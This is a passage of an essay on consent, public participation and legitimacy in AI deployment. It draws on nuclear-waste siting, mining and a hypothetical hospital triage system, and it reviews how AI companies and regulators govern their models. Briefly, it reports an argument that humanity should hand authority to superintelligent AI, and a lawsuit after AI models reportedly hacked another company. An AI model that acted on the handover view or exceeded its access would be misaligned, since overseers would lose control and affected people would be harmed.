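| Consultation | Asks for views, then decides | Whatever the organisation is willing to change | Nurses fill in a survey |
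| Joint work | Lets people help design or check the project | Details, and which questions get investigated | Patients help choose which failures to test for |
| Negotiation | Bargains over the terms | The terms, if the organisation needs an agreement | The nurses' union secures a right to overrule the ranking |
| Veto | Goes ahead only if people agree | Whether the project happens | A patients' council can reject the system |

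In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein, an adviser on American urban programmes, classed informing and consulting people as "tokenism" when they have no power to make anyone act on their views.

A veto gives people the most power over whether a project happens, but by itself it does little to improve the project. A patients' council that can only say yes or no may reject a system it would have accepted with one change. If patients instead help choose the tests, they may improve the system a great deal but still have no way to refuse it.

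The best evidence on these differences comes from the search for places to bury nuclear waste. A repository burdens one place for the benefit of a whole country, and governments have tried widely different degrees of public participation to build one. The U.S. Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board's *Designing a Process for Selecting a Site for a Deep-Mined, Geologic Repository* (2015) compares 24 attempts in ten countries. Processes that required consent produced a site in some countries and failed in others.

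### Two refusals at Wellenberg

In 1985 the government of Nidwalden, a Swiss canton of about 40,000 people, invited the waste company Nagra to investigate Mount Wellenberg as a site for low- and intermediate-level waste. The government consulted neither parliament nor residents. *Technical safety vs. public involvement* (Krütli, Flüeler and colleagues, 2010) describes how opponents then won voters a right of veto.

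The voters used it in 1995, when 52% rejected the repository. In Wolfenschiessen, the municipality that would have hosted it, 55% were in favour. A survey after the vote suggested that people worried about safety and compensation, and thought Nagra had been too fast and brusque. Nagra and the canton's government then changed the plan considerably:

- Operators would monitor the waste and be able to retrieve it.
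- Voters would decide only on an exploratory tunnel, instead of the whole repository.
- Every municipality in the canton would receive compensation, although Wolfenschiessen would still get far more than the others.
- A committee of experts with differing views would advise the canton.

In 2002, 57.5% voted against the new plan. It offered more safeguards and payments to more people, and required a smaller commitment, but lost by a larger margin than the earlier one.

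Nobody has data that fully explain the second result. Krütli and colleagues suggest that opponents were better at getting their supporters to vote, and that some residents resented having to vote again on something they had already rejected. It was also hard to change sides openly in a small canton. One opponent who was seriously reconsidering told the researchers that saying so in public was impossible because friends and business contacts would not understand.

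The two campaigns had also come to argue about different things, with supporters emphasising the technical improvements and opponents talking about trust and procedure. Opponents could cite the canton's own expert committee, which criticised Nagra for considering only one site. Safety was still the most common single topic in local newspaper coverage between 1989 and 2002, but communication, trust and democracy together made up 40% of the arguments.

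A grievance about procedure can last a long time, as it did in the neighbouring municipality of Dallenwil. Nagra had concentrated its information and negotiations on Wolfenschiessen, and Dallenwil's residents stood out in a later survey for feeling unfairly treated. The second plan offered them compensation, but 62.9% of them voted against the plan.

In that 2007 survey of 532 canton residents, only 6% of those who had voted no in 1995 said they voted yes in 2002, and 3% had switched the other way. Krütli and colleagues take this as evidence that early mistakes are hard to repair. But those switches would have slightly raised support for the repository, while support in the official count fell by 5.5 points. People who voted only once may account for the difference. Fewer than a third of the households contacted replied, and some respondents may have misremembered their votes.

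Supporters and opponents largely agreed on what would make a process fair. They wanted a transparent procedure, a comparison of alternative sites, early and full information, a chance for affected people to take part, and money for independent experts. An AI developer could offer all of these, though comparing alternatives would mean seriously considering having no AI system.

Wellenberg also shows that somebody has to decide who holds a veto. Wolfenschiessen voted yes twice, and the rest of the canton overruled it. Engelberg, a resort next to the site but in another canton, had no vote at all. Switzerland later removed the cantonal veto with a nuclear energy law that came into force in 2005.

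Nagra's *The safety issue harbours potential for controversy* explains that under the current Swiss procedure for siting a radioactive waste repository, experts assess the geology and the affected region deals with matters on the surface. Residents of one region set up a panel to examine safety, but Emmenegger (2026) finds that officials and experts still tend to treat lay people as unqualified to judge it. A poll that Nagra commissioned nevertheless found majorities willing to accept a repository, both nationally and in Nördlich Lägern, the proposed host region (gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance* (2024)). People may therefore accept a project they cannot veto, though accepting it is not the same as consenting to it. In the region, 73% of residents also thought the repository was likely to cause tensions among them.

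### How much a fair process counts

Before the first Wellenberg vote, Oberholzer-Gee, Bohnet and Frey, two of whom also worked on the Swiss compensation survey, asked people how Switzerland should choose a site. *Fairness and Competence in Democratic Decisions* (1997) reports the answers of 206 people living outside Wolfenschiessen. The interviewers stressed that every procedure would consider only technically suitable sites.

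| How to choose the site | Found it acceptable |
|---|---|
| The government negotiates until a community volunteers | 70.4% |
| Experts propose a site, and the host community and canton can refuse | 57.8% |
| Foreign experts decide | 34.9% |
| The whole country votes | 33.5% |
| A lottery decides | 26.2% |
| The government promises generous payment to communities that volunteer | 20.4% |
| The community willing to pay least to avoid the waste gets it | 2.9% |

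The two most popular procedures let the community refuse, whereas in a national vote everyone else can outvote it. Communities could also refuse under the procedure that offered them a generous payment, but only a fifth of people found that procedure acceptable. People seem to have understood that communities could refuse the payment, since they ranked this procedure second for local influence. A right to refuse may not help much if people dislike the idea of buying a community's agreement.

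People were typically 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to find a procedure acceptable for each extra point they gave it for fairness on a six-point scale. An extra point for safety added only 3 to 7 percentage points. This doesn't show that fairness matters more than safety, because the interviewers had already ruled out unsuitable sites.

Members of the Wellenberg research team later ran three small experiments. Participants ranked 11 imagined siting decisions, which varied in how fair the procedure was, how the authorities chose between suitable regions, and what happened to the country's energy supply. In the first two experiments, the energy outcome accounted for 47% and 48% of the influence on people's rankings, and the procedure for 30% and 34%. When the researchers limited the outcome in the third experiment to whether the country would build a repository and a new nuclear plant,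 the procedure's share rose to 45% and the outcome's fell to 28%.

How much fair process matters therefore depends partly on what researchers compare it with. The 192 participants were mostly students, and the researchers did not recruit them from places that might get a repository. Every site also met minimum geological standards, so these experiments don't compare fairness with safety.

A process can be fair without giving people control over the decision. Krütli (2015) concludes that clear rules, transparency and meaningful information matter more to people than having a voice or the power to decide. Krütli also calls a fair procedure "a prerequisite for acceptance" but "no guarantee" of it.

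*Reconsidering Barriers to Wind Power Projects* (Firestone, Hoen and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar pattern in a survey of Americans who live within five miles of wind turbines. People who thought the planning process had been fair had more positive attitudes to their local wind farm. Respondents were more likely to call the process fair if the developer had been open and if the community could influence the outcome. As in the mining surveys, people who like the turbines may simply remember the process more kindly.

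### Yucca Mountain, Eurajoki and Östhammar

A 1982 law let an American state veto a nuclear-waste repository, but Congress could override the veto. By 1986 officials had narrowed the search to sites in Washington, Texas and Nevada, and they faced opposition in all three states (Western Confluence's *Principles for siting a nuclear waste repository*). The next year Congress told them to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *How Nuclear Waste Got So Boring*, the other candidate states supported this, which left Nevada isolated.

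Nevada kept fighting, and Congress has not funded the project since 2010, according to CGEP (2021), an energy policy centre at Columbia University. Congress had the power to override the state but still did not get a repository.

Sweden also began without asking communities. Its nuclear waste company, SKB, drilled test holes around the country until protests stopped it in 1985. In 1992 it wrote to all 286 municipalities to ask for volunteers (Metlay, *Consent-Based Siting*, 2013). Two in the north showed interest but pulled out after residents opposed the idea in referendums. SKB then turned to places that already had nuclear facilities, and in 2009 it chose one of them, Östhammar, for its repository. The municipal council could have refused but approved the repository in 2020. Construction began in January 2025 (Beyond Nuclear, *Consent Based Siting and Success Stories*, 2025).

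In Finland, the nuclear company TVO named its first site for investigation in 1986 but dropped it after local resistance. A law passed the following year gave municipalities a veto. Eurajoki's council approved a used fuel repository by 20 votes to 7 in January 2000, on condition that it took only Finnish waste. The government granted an operating licence in October 2026, although the regulator must still inspect the facility before it opens (World Nuclear News, *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository*, 2026).

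The contrast makes a strong case for a veto that nobody can override, but the veto wasn't the only reason the Nordic projects succeeded. *Role of the host communities in final disposal of spent nuclear fuel* (Kari, Kojo and Lehtonen, 2021) describes several other advantages those projects had.

Both municipalities already had nuclear power stations, while Nevada had none. Posiva, the company building the Finnish repository, concluded in 1999 that people in places with nuclear power stations would be less afraid of a repository. Finns also had exceptionally high trust in their nuclear safety regulator.

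Money mattered too. Eurajoki had opposed a repository in the 1980s but changed its position by the mid-1990s. In 2010, almost a third of its tax revenue came from TVO and Posiva. But Kari (2020) found that residents accepted the repository partly because of their relationship with the company, not only because of economic dependence.

In Sweden, Östhammar and its rival Oskarshamn negotiated a development programme worth €160–216 million, with 75% going to whichever did not get the repository. This made it less likely that either would agree just for the money.

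Refusals were also easier to accept because most of Finland and Sweden sits on suitable rock, so a company that one municipality turned away could try another.

Sweden and Finland gave municipalities a similar veto but very different roles before deciding whether to use it. In Sweden, Östhammar received money from the national nuclear waste fund to review SKB's work. It commissioned a university to check the research and demanded unlimited access to the results of site investigations. It also trained local representatives in subjects ranging from chemistry to environmental ethics. In Finland, Eurajoki had no such funding and left safety to the regulator.

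Both councils said yes, so a municipality can evidently approve a project without studying it closely. But Östhammar was much better able to judge what it was agreeing to.

Elsewhere, communities have used a right to refuse. In Cumbria, in north-west England, two borough councils voted in 2013 to continue looking for a nuclear waste site, but the county council voted no and the government stopped the search. One suggested reason was doubt that the government would let communities withdraw later. In Japan, voters in Toyo removed their mayor, who had volunteered the town for a study. Metlay uses such cases to argue that the evidence for consent-based siting is weaker than its American supporters claim.

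### Waihi and Barendrecht

People affected by a decision can win protections without having a veto, as residents did in Waihi, a New Zealand town with a long history of gold mining. The mining company Newmont wanted to dig a new mine, Correnso, beneath people's homes, and received permission in 2013 after hearings and negotiations. The terms included limits on vibration from blasting, payments to affected households and offers to buy some of the houses. Some residents still opposed the mine, but they had helped to secure terms that the authorities could enforce.

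In Barendrecht, a Dutch town near Rotterdam, Shell planned to store carbon dioxide from a refinery in empty gas fields underground. *What Happened in Barendrecht?* (Feenstra, Mikunda and Brunsting, 2010) describes how Shell and the national government settled much of the plan before involving the town. At public meetings, residents were then presented with a location and a technology that others had chosen. The national government approved the project in 2009 over the town council's objections, but cancelled it a year later because of delays and a complete lack of local support.

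*It's Not Only About Safety* (Terwel, ter Mors and Daamen, 2012) surveyed 811 residents. They worried about safety, but also about the value of their homes, and they thought the process had been unfair. More evidence that the gas fields would not leak could have addressed only the worry about safety.

The two towns differed in more than participation. People in Waihi were used to mining, and many had earned a living from it, whereas Barendrecht would have stored a refinery's waste gas and received little in return.

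### What AI developers have asked the public

AI developers have run several exercises in public participation. None has given people a power like Östhammar's.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write rules for a chatbot. The sample roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online tool that lets people vote on one another's statements and add their own. They cast 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements, according to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023).

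Anthropic removed duplicate, irrelevant or technically infeasible statements, and turned the remaining ones with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of the ideas overlapped with the company's own list. Anthropic then trained one small model on each list. The model trained on the public's principles did about as well as the other on tests of language and mathematics, and showed less social bias.

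This is good evidence that members of the public can write usable rules. But Anthropic added only one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Participants could not decide whether Anthropic should release a model, and people outside the United States had no part in the exercise.

That year, OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* programme instead gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to test ways for the public to decide how AI should behave. The company said at the start that the results would not be binding, at least for now. In its January 2024 review, it reported that teams had struggled to reach people with little internet access. It also set up a team called Collective Alignment to continue the work.

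In August 2025 that team published a study in which more than 1,000 people from several countries ranked a chatbot's possible answers to difficult questions and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Where the two differed, staff drafted changes, then adopted some and rejected or postponed others. Participants influenced the rules for a widely used product, but the company chose the questions and made the final decisions.

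Also in 2025, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab announced a forum on AI agents with companies including Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal. In such a forum, as in a citizens' assembly, members of the public study and discuss a subject before giving their views. This one was meant to advise the companies on how agents should behave, not to decide whether the companies should offer them.

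In the table's terms, these exercises were mostly consultation, with some joint work. They also took place after the companies had made the largest decision, which was to release their chatbots. A representative sample would not have solved this problem. It also might not have given much weight to people with an unusually large stake, such as translators who were losing work to those chatbots.

It is hard to see who could hold a veto over a chatbot with users in most countries, but the people affected by a particular deployment are easier to identify. Before it signs a contract, the hospital could pay for patients and nurses to hire their own expert, and ask the patients and nurses to compare the AI system with hiring more nurses. The American review board recommends making the final choice of a repository site only after extensive underground investigation, so that communities know what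 they are agreeing to. The hospital could likewise run a trial before asking patients and nurses for a final answer, and promise to remove the system if they say no.

### Whether participation is too slow and too easy to capture

Developers may object that this takes too long. Sweden took 28 years to get from SKB's letter to Östhammar's approval, while AI companies release new models every few months.

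But imposing a decision can be slower. The search at Wellenberg lasted 17 years without producing a repository, and the United States still has none almost four decades after choosing Yucca Mountain. In Finland, the council voted within about a year of Posiva naming the site, while the regulator's safety review for the operating licence took more than four years. In the Swiss survey, the time a procedure would take had no significant effect on whether people found it acceptable.

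AI needs a faster method of consultation than nuclear waste, which stays dangerous for thousands of years. The hospital could agree with patients in advance which changes need a new decision, such as using the system to refuse admission rather than to order the queue. It would then not have to consult everyone about each software update.

Capture is a more serious worry. Organised opponents can dominate a public meeting, as the British debate on GM crops showed, and a company can win over a community that depends on its taxes. Choosing participants at random makes it harder for campaigners to take over, and independent funding, like Östhammar's, makes people less reliant on the developer's experts. But whoever sets the agenda still has a lot of influence, and a random panel can't consent on behalf of people who never chose it.

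A veto can also do harm. In the invented hospital example, 15 more patients would die each year if a patients' council refused the AI system outright. If the council could also propose changes, it might ask for nurses to keep assessing patients who speak little English, which would save more lives than the hospital's own plan.

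## Showing by what right a developer decides

A patients' council could turn down the hospital's AI system, but it would have no say over the company that trained the underlying model. That company decides what the model refuses to do and when a new version replaces the old one, and those decisions affect every hospital that uses the model. Someone can accept that the system is safe, receive a fair share of the gains, and still ask what gives the company the right to make these decisions.

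### Why good behaviour does not settle who should rule

AI researchers call a system *aligned* when it reliably pursues good goals. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that an aligned system can still lack legitimacy. Legitimacy concerns who had the right to choose the system's goals, and Abiri treats it as a belief among the people subject to a power.

Abiri starts from the claim that AI systems already govern people, because they rank what people say online, filter job applicants and sort claims. People judge whoever governs them partly by results, but also by who made the rules, whether they can follow the reasons, and whether they can challenge a decision. Better results therefore address only some of people's concerns, and Abiri thinks even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy.

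Abiri's main evidence is social media. The platforms let far more people publish, organise and find an audience than newspapers and broadcasters had. The public still came to question why a few companies should decide who gets heard, and the platforms faced tighter regulation and the prospect of losing users.

This is a weaker test than Abiri suggests. Many critics of the platforms complained about harm, such as bullying and false information, so a harmless platform might have met less resistance. People also kept using the platforms in enormous numbers. Still, the platforms' usefulness did not settle who should set their rules. Robotaxis come closer to separating concerns about safety from concerns about power, because Sam Schwartz changed his mind about Waymo's crash record but still worried about letting robotaxis into New York.

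People can also see a power as legitimate when it is not. Abiri cites Fu, Xu and Zhang (2021), who found that people in China saw policies as more legitimate when they had the form of law, even without independent courts or guaranteed rights behind them. This was true even of online censorship. Signs of fair treatment had a larger effect, but legal form had some effect by itself.

A developer could use the same technique by publishing a rulebook, appointing a review panel and holding hearings without changing anything as a result. Abiri calls this legitimacy-washing. If it worked, legitimacy as measured by surveys would rise even though nobody had gained any control over the developer. A developer therefore also has to meet the moral standard.

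### Depending on someone's goodwill

One account of that standard comes from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy unconnected with the American party. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree when someone else can interfere in their choices without having to consider their interests or opinions. He calls this domination. The usual example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give a harsh order, but the slave lives well only while the master stays kind.

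Suppose the hospital's vendor charges little for a system that works well, and fixes whatever the nurses complain about. But the contract lets the vendor change the ranking rules whenever it likes, and after five years the hospital can no longer run its emergency department without the system. The nurses start to word their complaints carefully, and the managers avoid criticising the vendor in public. The vendor has harmed nobody, so a safety case would show no problem. On Pettit's view there is still a problem, because the hospital depends on the vendor's goodwill.

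A good safety case could include the chance that a new owner raises prices or neglects the system. A sceptic could therefore treat abuse of power as just another risk, and argue that power does no damage unless someone abuses it. But even if the chance of abuse were tiny, the managers would still be keeping quiet today.

Another objection is that, by this argument, too much would count as domination. A town's only bakery has some unchecked power over its customers, and so does any government strong enough to control an AI company. Pettit answers that power stops being domination when the people under it can effectively control and contest it, which is a demanding standard for governments too. The bakery's power is limited because its customers can buy bread in the next town. The argument is strongest where the stakes are high and leaving is difficult, so it applies more to AI in an emergency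 department than to most chatbots.

People can't contest power they can't see. The philosopher Seth Lazar uses the term "automatic authorities" for automated systems that largely determine what people can know and have, and which options are open to them. According to Abiri, Lazar argues that those who design and deploy such systems owe the public an explanation good enough for a reasonable person to work out whether the power held over them is legitimate.

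This duty goes beyond explaining individual results. The hospital could tell a patient that her normal heart rate put her behind two other people. To meet Lazar's standard, it would also have to tell her who decided how much heart rate should count, and under what authority. Abiri adds that a company can publish stable principles, give plain-language reasons for important decisions and offer a predictable way to have those decisions reviewed, rather than trace every output through the model's inner workings. But an explanation alone does not change who holds power. A patient who learns that the vendor's sales team set the priorities has better grounds to complain, and she still cannot change them.

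### Integration, familiarity and contestation

Abiri proposes three principles for making AI rules legitimate:

- *Integration* means making the rules in institutions that people already recognise as entitled to make them. For the hospital, a health regulator might set the priorities for ranking patients after a public process.
- *Familiarity* means presenting rules and reasons in forms that people know and can learn to use. The hospital could keep one plain-language rulebook and announce important changes in advance.
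- *Contestation* means giving people a credible second look at a decision. A patient could ask an impartial reviewer to reconsider her case by a fixed deadline, and the reviewer could correct both the ranking and the rule behind it.

A company can achieve much of the second and third by itself, but it can't meet the first by improving its own procedures, because the first requires somebody else to have authority over the rules. Abiri proposes "public constitutional AI", in which a public institution adopts a model's governing principles, publishes its reasons and revises the principles through public procedures. Abiri would reserve this for systems that significantly affect speech, opportunities or legal outcomes.

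Integration is also the riskiest of the three. A government that can write a model's principles can order the model to praise the government. Abiri requires credible representation and open proceedings, and says that the process becomes mere ceremony without them. Many countries don't meet those conditions. A model with users around the world has no single public to write its rules, so Abiri suggests that one place adopt a basic set and other places add their own. People in those other places would still have had no part in writing the basic set.

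### Five questions for a developer

These arguments suggest five questions that an outsider can put to a developer. The table gives brief answers for five sets of rules.

| Rules | Who wrote them? | Who can change them? | Who can stop a deployment? | Who can remove the decision-makers? | Where can an affected person appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's content rules | Meta | Meta | Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most shareholder votes | The Oversight Board, if it takes the case |
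| Anthropic's constitution for Claude | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Its board, most of which a trust can appoint | The courts, if the company broke a law |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI's safety committee | The nonprofit that controls the company | The courts, if the company broke a law |
| The White House accord | The companies' leaders | Those who signed it | The companies | The accord adds nobody | The accord offers nowhere |
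| The EU AI Act | The European Parliament and national governments | The same bodies | The European Commission | Parliament can dismiss the Commission | National authorities and the courts |

Meta created its Oversight Board to review decisions about posts on its platforms. The board publishes reasoned opinions, as a court would, and its rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but it can only make recommendations on wider policy. Abiri accepts that such procedures can make decisions less arbitrary, but argues that they can justify only how Meta moderates speech, not why Meta should have so much power over it. Abiri also cites the legal scholar Evelyn Douek on how the board's dependence on Meta limits its independence and access to data. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech and ended its American fact-checking programme. The board later criticised how hastily Meta had announced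 the changes, but had no power to prevent them.

The principles that AI companies write for their models do fairly well on familiarity, because anyone can read them. They do badly on integration, because company staff write and revise them, and Anthropic and OpenAI kept the final decision when they ran public exercises. Anthropic calls its document a "constitution", which may suggest more than it provides. Citizens can usually amend a country's constitution through their representatives and ask a court to enforce it, but a Claude user can do neither with Anthropic's.

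### Trusts and foundations

Anthropic and OpenAI both have unusual structures meant to stop investors from controlling everything. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic's founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters when the company sold shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which exists to protect the company's mission, can appoint a majority of the directors.

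A trust that doesn't need a higher share price can support a director who wants to delay a profitable product, but it is less clear how firmly it can do so. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Shortly before the share sale, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust agreement was not public and that trustees choose their own successors. Even if nobody could overrule the trust, the objection from power would remain mostly unanswered, because the trust would be independent of investors but a nurse or a translator who thought the trustees had failed could not vote them out.

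A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI under an agreement with California's attorney general. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website run by critics, objects that only two of the foundation's 11 directors do not also sit on the company's board. The other nine have duties both to the foundation's mission and to a company that seeks returns for its investors. Still, the agreement required the foundation to add one of those two directors, so an attorney general elected by California's voters had some influence over who oversees OpenAI.

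According to Syzov (2026) on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, that new director, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, also joined the board's safety committee, which has the final say on releasing new models. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also thought the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". It is sensible to judge the committee that way too, so outsiders can give it some credit for its formal power, and more if they see it block a release.

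OpenAI's history shows that a board's formal power is not enough without the support of people who can quit or withhold money. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days after his dismissal. Most of the directors who had removed him then left.

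### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", hire an independent auditor to assess them, and have a board committee review the findings. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg said the companies' leaders had drafted the principles.

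Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, "almost like a constitution". But the signatories announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. These pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

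The accord could still do some good. Outside auditors may find faults that a company's staff have missed or played down, and a public deadline makes it embarrassing to do nothing. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian think tank the Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. The accord's text also leaves open the possibility that governments will later turn its steps into law.

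However, the accord is a weak answer to the objection from power. The companies wrote the principles and will hire the auditors, who will report to committees of the companies' own boards. An audit can show whether a company's controls work, which is evidence about harm, but not why the company should be the one to choose them. The president's signature adds some democratic authority, because voters elected him, but Congress did not debate the accord and the people affected have no right to invoke it.

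### Regulators' powers under the EU AI Act

Most of the five questions have better answers under the European Union's AI Act. An elected parliament and the governments of the member states adopted the Act and can amend it. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, could now evaluate those models and restrict their access to the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote. People who think a company has broken the Act can complain to a national authority, and they have a right to an explanation of some decisions made with high-risk systems.

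These powers make a company accountable to a body it did not choose. They may not satisfy someone who objects to a model that obeys every rule. The Act mainly protects health, safety and fundamental rights, so the Commission can act against a dangerous model more easily than against a safe one that has made hospitals dependent on a single vendor. Europeans who want to limit a vendor's power of this kind would need competition law or new legislation. People outside the EU may benefit if companies change their products everywhere, but they have no vote on the rules.

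### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 AI executives argued publicly about a larger transfer of power, from people to AI systems. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. On this view, once an AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, keeping humans in charge leads to avoidable deaths and becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare handing over authority to driving less once self-driving cars are safer.

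Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want AI to take over decisions in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic told Axios that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Altman said people should have agency over the future.

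Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reports in Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he said AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Amodei also said that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He distinguished between an AI that governs society, which he opposes, and one that completes a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks on the topic. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything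 different in their products".

Mills attributes to the employees the view that better performance is a reason to transfer authority. Amodei replies that efficiency is not enough, and Abiri takes the same position. The executives' stated principles are therefore closer than their quarrel suggests, and the harder problem is applying them.

Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task helps with clear cases. An AI that writes a country's tax laws would be governing, while one that designs a drug is completing a task. The hospital's system does both, because ordering the queue also decides who waits in pain. For cases like this, it is more useful to ask whether patients have any control over the priorities and whether somebody can overrule the result.

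"Human control" also doesn't specify which humans should have control. A model that obeys its company's chief executive in everything is under human control, but everyone else would still live under a power they can't check, and the model's obedience could make that power greater.

### The case for letting developers decide

Developers can reasonably answer that people choose to use their products and can switch to a competitor. Companies must obey the law, and anyone they injure can sue. If voters want stricter rules, they can elect governments that will pass them, and a legislature that leaves a product alone has arguably made a democratic decision too. Nobody needed the public's permission to sell word processors. If companies needed that permission for AI, people who disliked a product could deny it to people who wanted it. Giving these decisions to government could also concentrate power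 further, since competing companies at least write different rules.

An adult who picks a chatbot from several similar ones can leave if she dislikes the company's rules, and the company knows it. Her freedom to leave is the kind of check that Pettit's argument requires, and it mostly justifies the company in setting those rules. The check weakens if all the companies adopt the same rules or if switching means losing years of work.

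The answer works less well for people who never chose the product. A hospital picks its triage system, and a patient with chest pains can't shop around for another emergency department. An employer picks the software that rejects a job applicant. A translator may lose work because her clients use a chatbot that she has never opened. In each case, somebody freely chose the product, but that doesn't show that the person bearing the consequences agreed to its use.

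The law protects such people only as far as lawmakers have addressed their problem. The United States has rules on discrimination and fraud that apply to AI, and Duball reports that states have been passing laws on chatbots and automated decisions. Duball also describes a class action against OpenAI after its models hacked another company, Hugging Face. A lawsuit can give people a real review of a developer's decision, but usually only after an injury, and only if the developer broke a law.

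Congress was at an impasse over wider AI legislation, which Trump opposed. A legislature gives companies some democratic authority when it examines a question and votes to leave them alone, but much less when it can't agree on anything. A company that has lobbied against a law can't fairly treat the law's absence as the public's permission. None of this gives a say to a patient in Kenya, who can't vote in the country where the company sets its rules.

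A developer can't give itself a legislature's authority, but it can accept limits on its own power before any law requires them. The hospital's vendor could agree not to change the ranking priorities without the hospital's approval, and to help the hospital move to a competitor if asked. Patients could take complaints to a reviewer whom neither the vendor nor the hospital can dismiss. These limits would slow some updates, and the vendor might lose a customer, but they would give nurses and patients protection that doesn't depend on the vendor's goodwill.

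## Judging whether consent has been given

A vendor that accepts limits on its power still can't conclude that patients and nurses have consented to its system. Mining companies have often claimed a social licence instead of consent, and AI executives now use similar language. Critics have explained for more than a decade why such a claim is hard to check.

### Criticisms of the social licence

Owen and Kemp (2013), in *Social licence and mining*, argue that the idea of social licence took hold because it helped the mining industry deal with opposition. They found that a 2002 report on mining and sustainable development portrayed the industry as under threat and tied social licence closely to the industry's survival. They accept that the idea got companies talking about social issues, but argue that it gave companies and communities no shared plan for development and no way to restore lost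 confidence.

Part of the problem is what companies count as a risk. *Differentiated social risk* (Kemp, Worden and Owen, 2016) points out that the mining industry uses "social risk" both for the harm a mine does to people and for the harm angry people can do to the mine. A company that confuses the two will notice harm to people mainly when it leads to protest. If the hospital made the same mistake, it would respond quickly to the nurses' union and overlook longer waits among patients who speak little English, because those patients rarely complain.

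Another criticism is that nobody issues a social licence. Luke Malpass, of a business-backed research organisation in New Zealand, objected that companies cannot apply for one and that the licence has no compliance conditions or objective criteria. Malpass thinks parliament already expresses the community's will through the law. Jenkins (2018), in *Can I See Your Social Licence Please?*, replies that democracy also depends on discussion outside parliament, but agrees that "licence" suggests something much more definite than public support ever is, and would retire the term.

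The licence's terms are also unwritten. Managers at the Canadian forestry company MacMillan Bloedel looked for a definition in the late 1990s and couldn't find one, "so we made one up", one of them told a newspaper that Vanclay quotes. They decided it meant meeting social expectations beyond what the law requires. That definition is reasonable, but a company free to choose its own can choose one it already meets. It can also choose who counts as the community, since, as Taylor (2025) observes, a company can't be certain whom it should engage.

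Defenders of social licence accept some of these points. The term came from industry, but *The Social Licence to Operate*, a 2023 book chapter, says it described a power communities already had to impose serious costs on an operation they found unacceptable. Vanclay agrees companies cannot grant themselves a licence, but thinks the concept, used with care, empowers communities and gives project staff a reason to consider their views.

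*Comparing reflexive and assertive approaches to social licence and social impact assessment* (Parsons and Luke, 2021) examines two proposed coal and coal seam gas projects in Australia to separate good uses of social licence from bad ones. In what the paper calls the assertive approach, a company uses data selectively to "prove" that a community approves. In the reflexive approach, researchers study the community impartially and openly, and include everyone affected. Parsons and Luke found that the reflexive approach is more likely where researchers are professionally independent and regulators support them.

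The defence works if "social licence" describes a relationship that a company has to keep earning, but it doesn't make the licence a form of permission. A community may be able to withhold the licence only if it can do something like block roads or win lawsuits, and consent should not depend on how much trouble people can cause.

### Free, prior and informed consent

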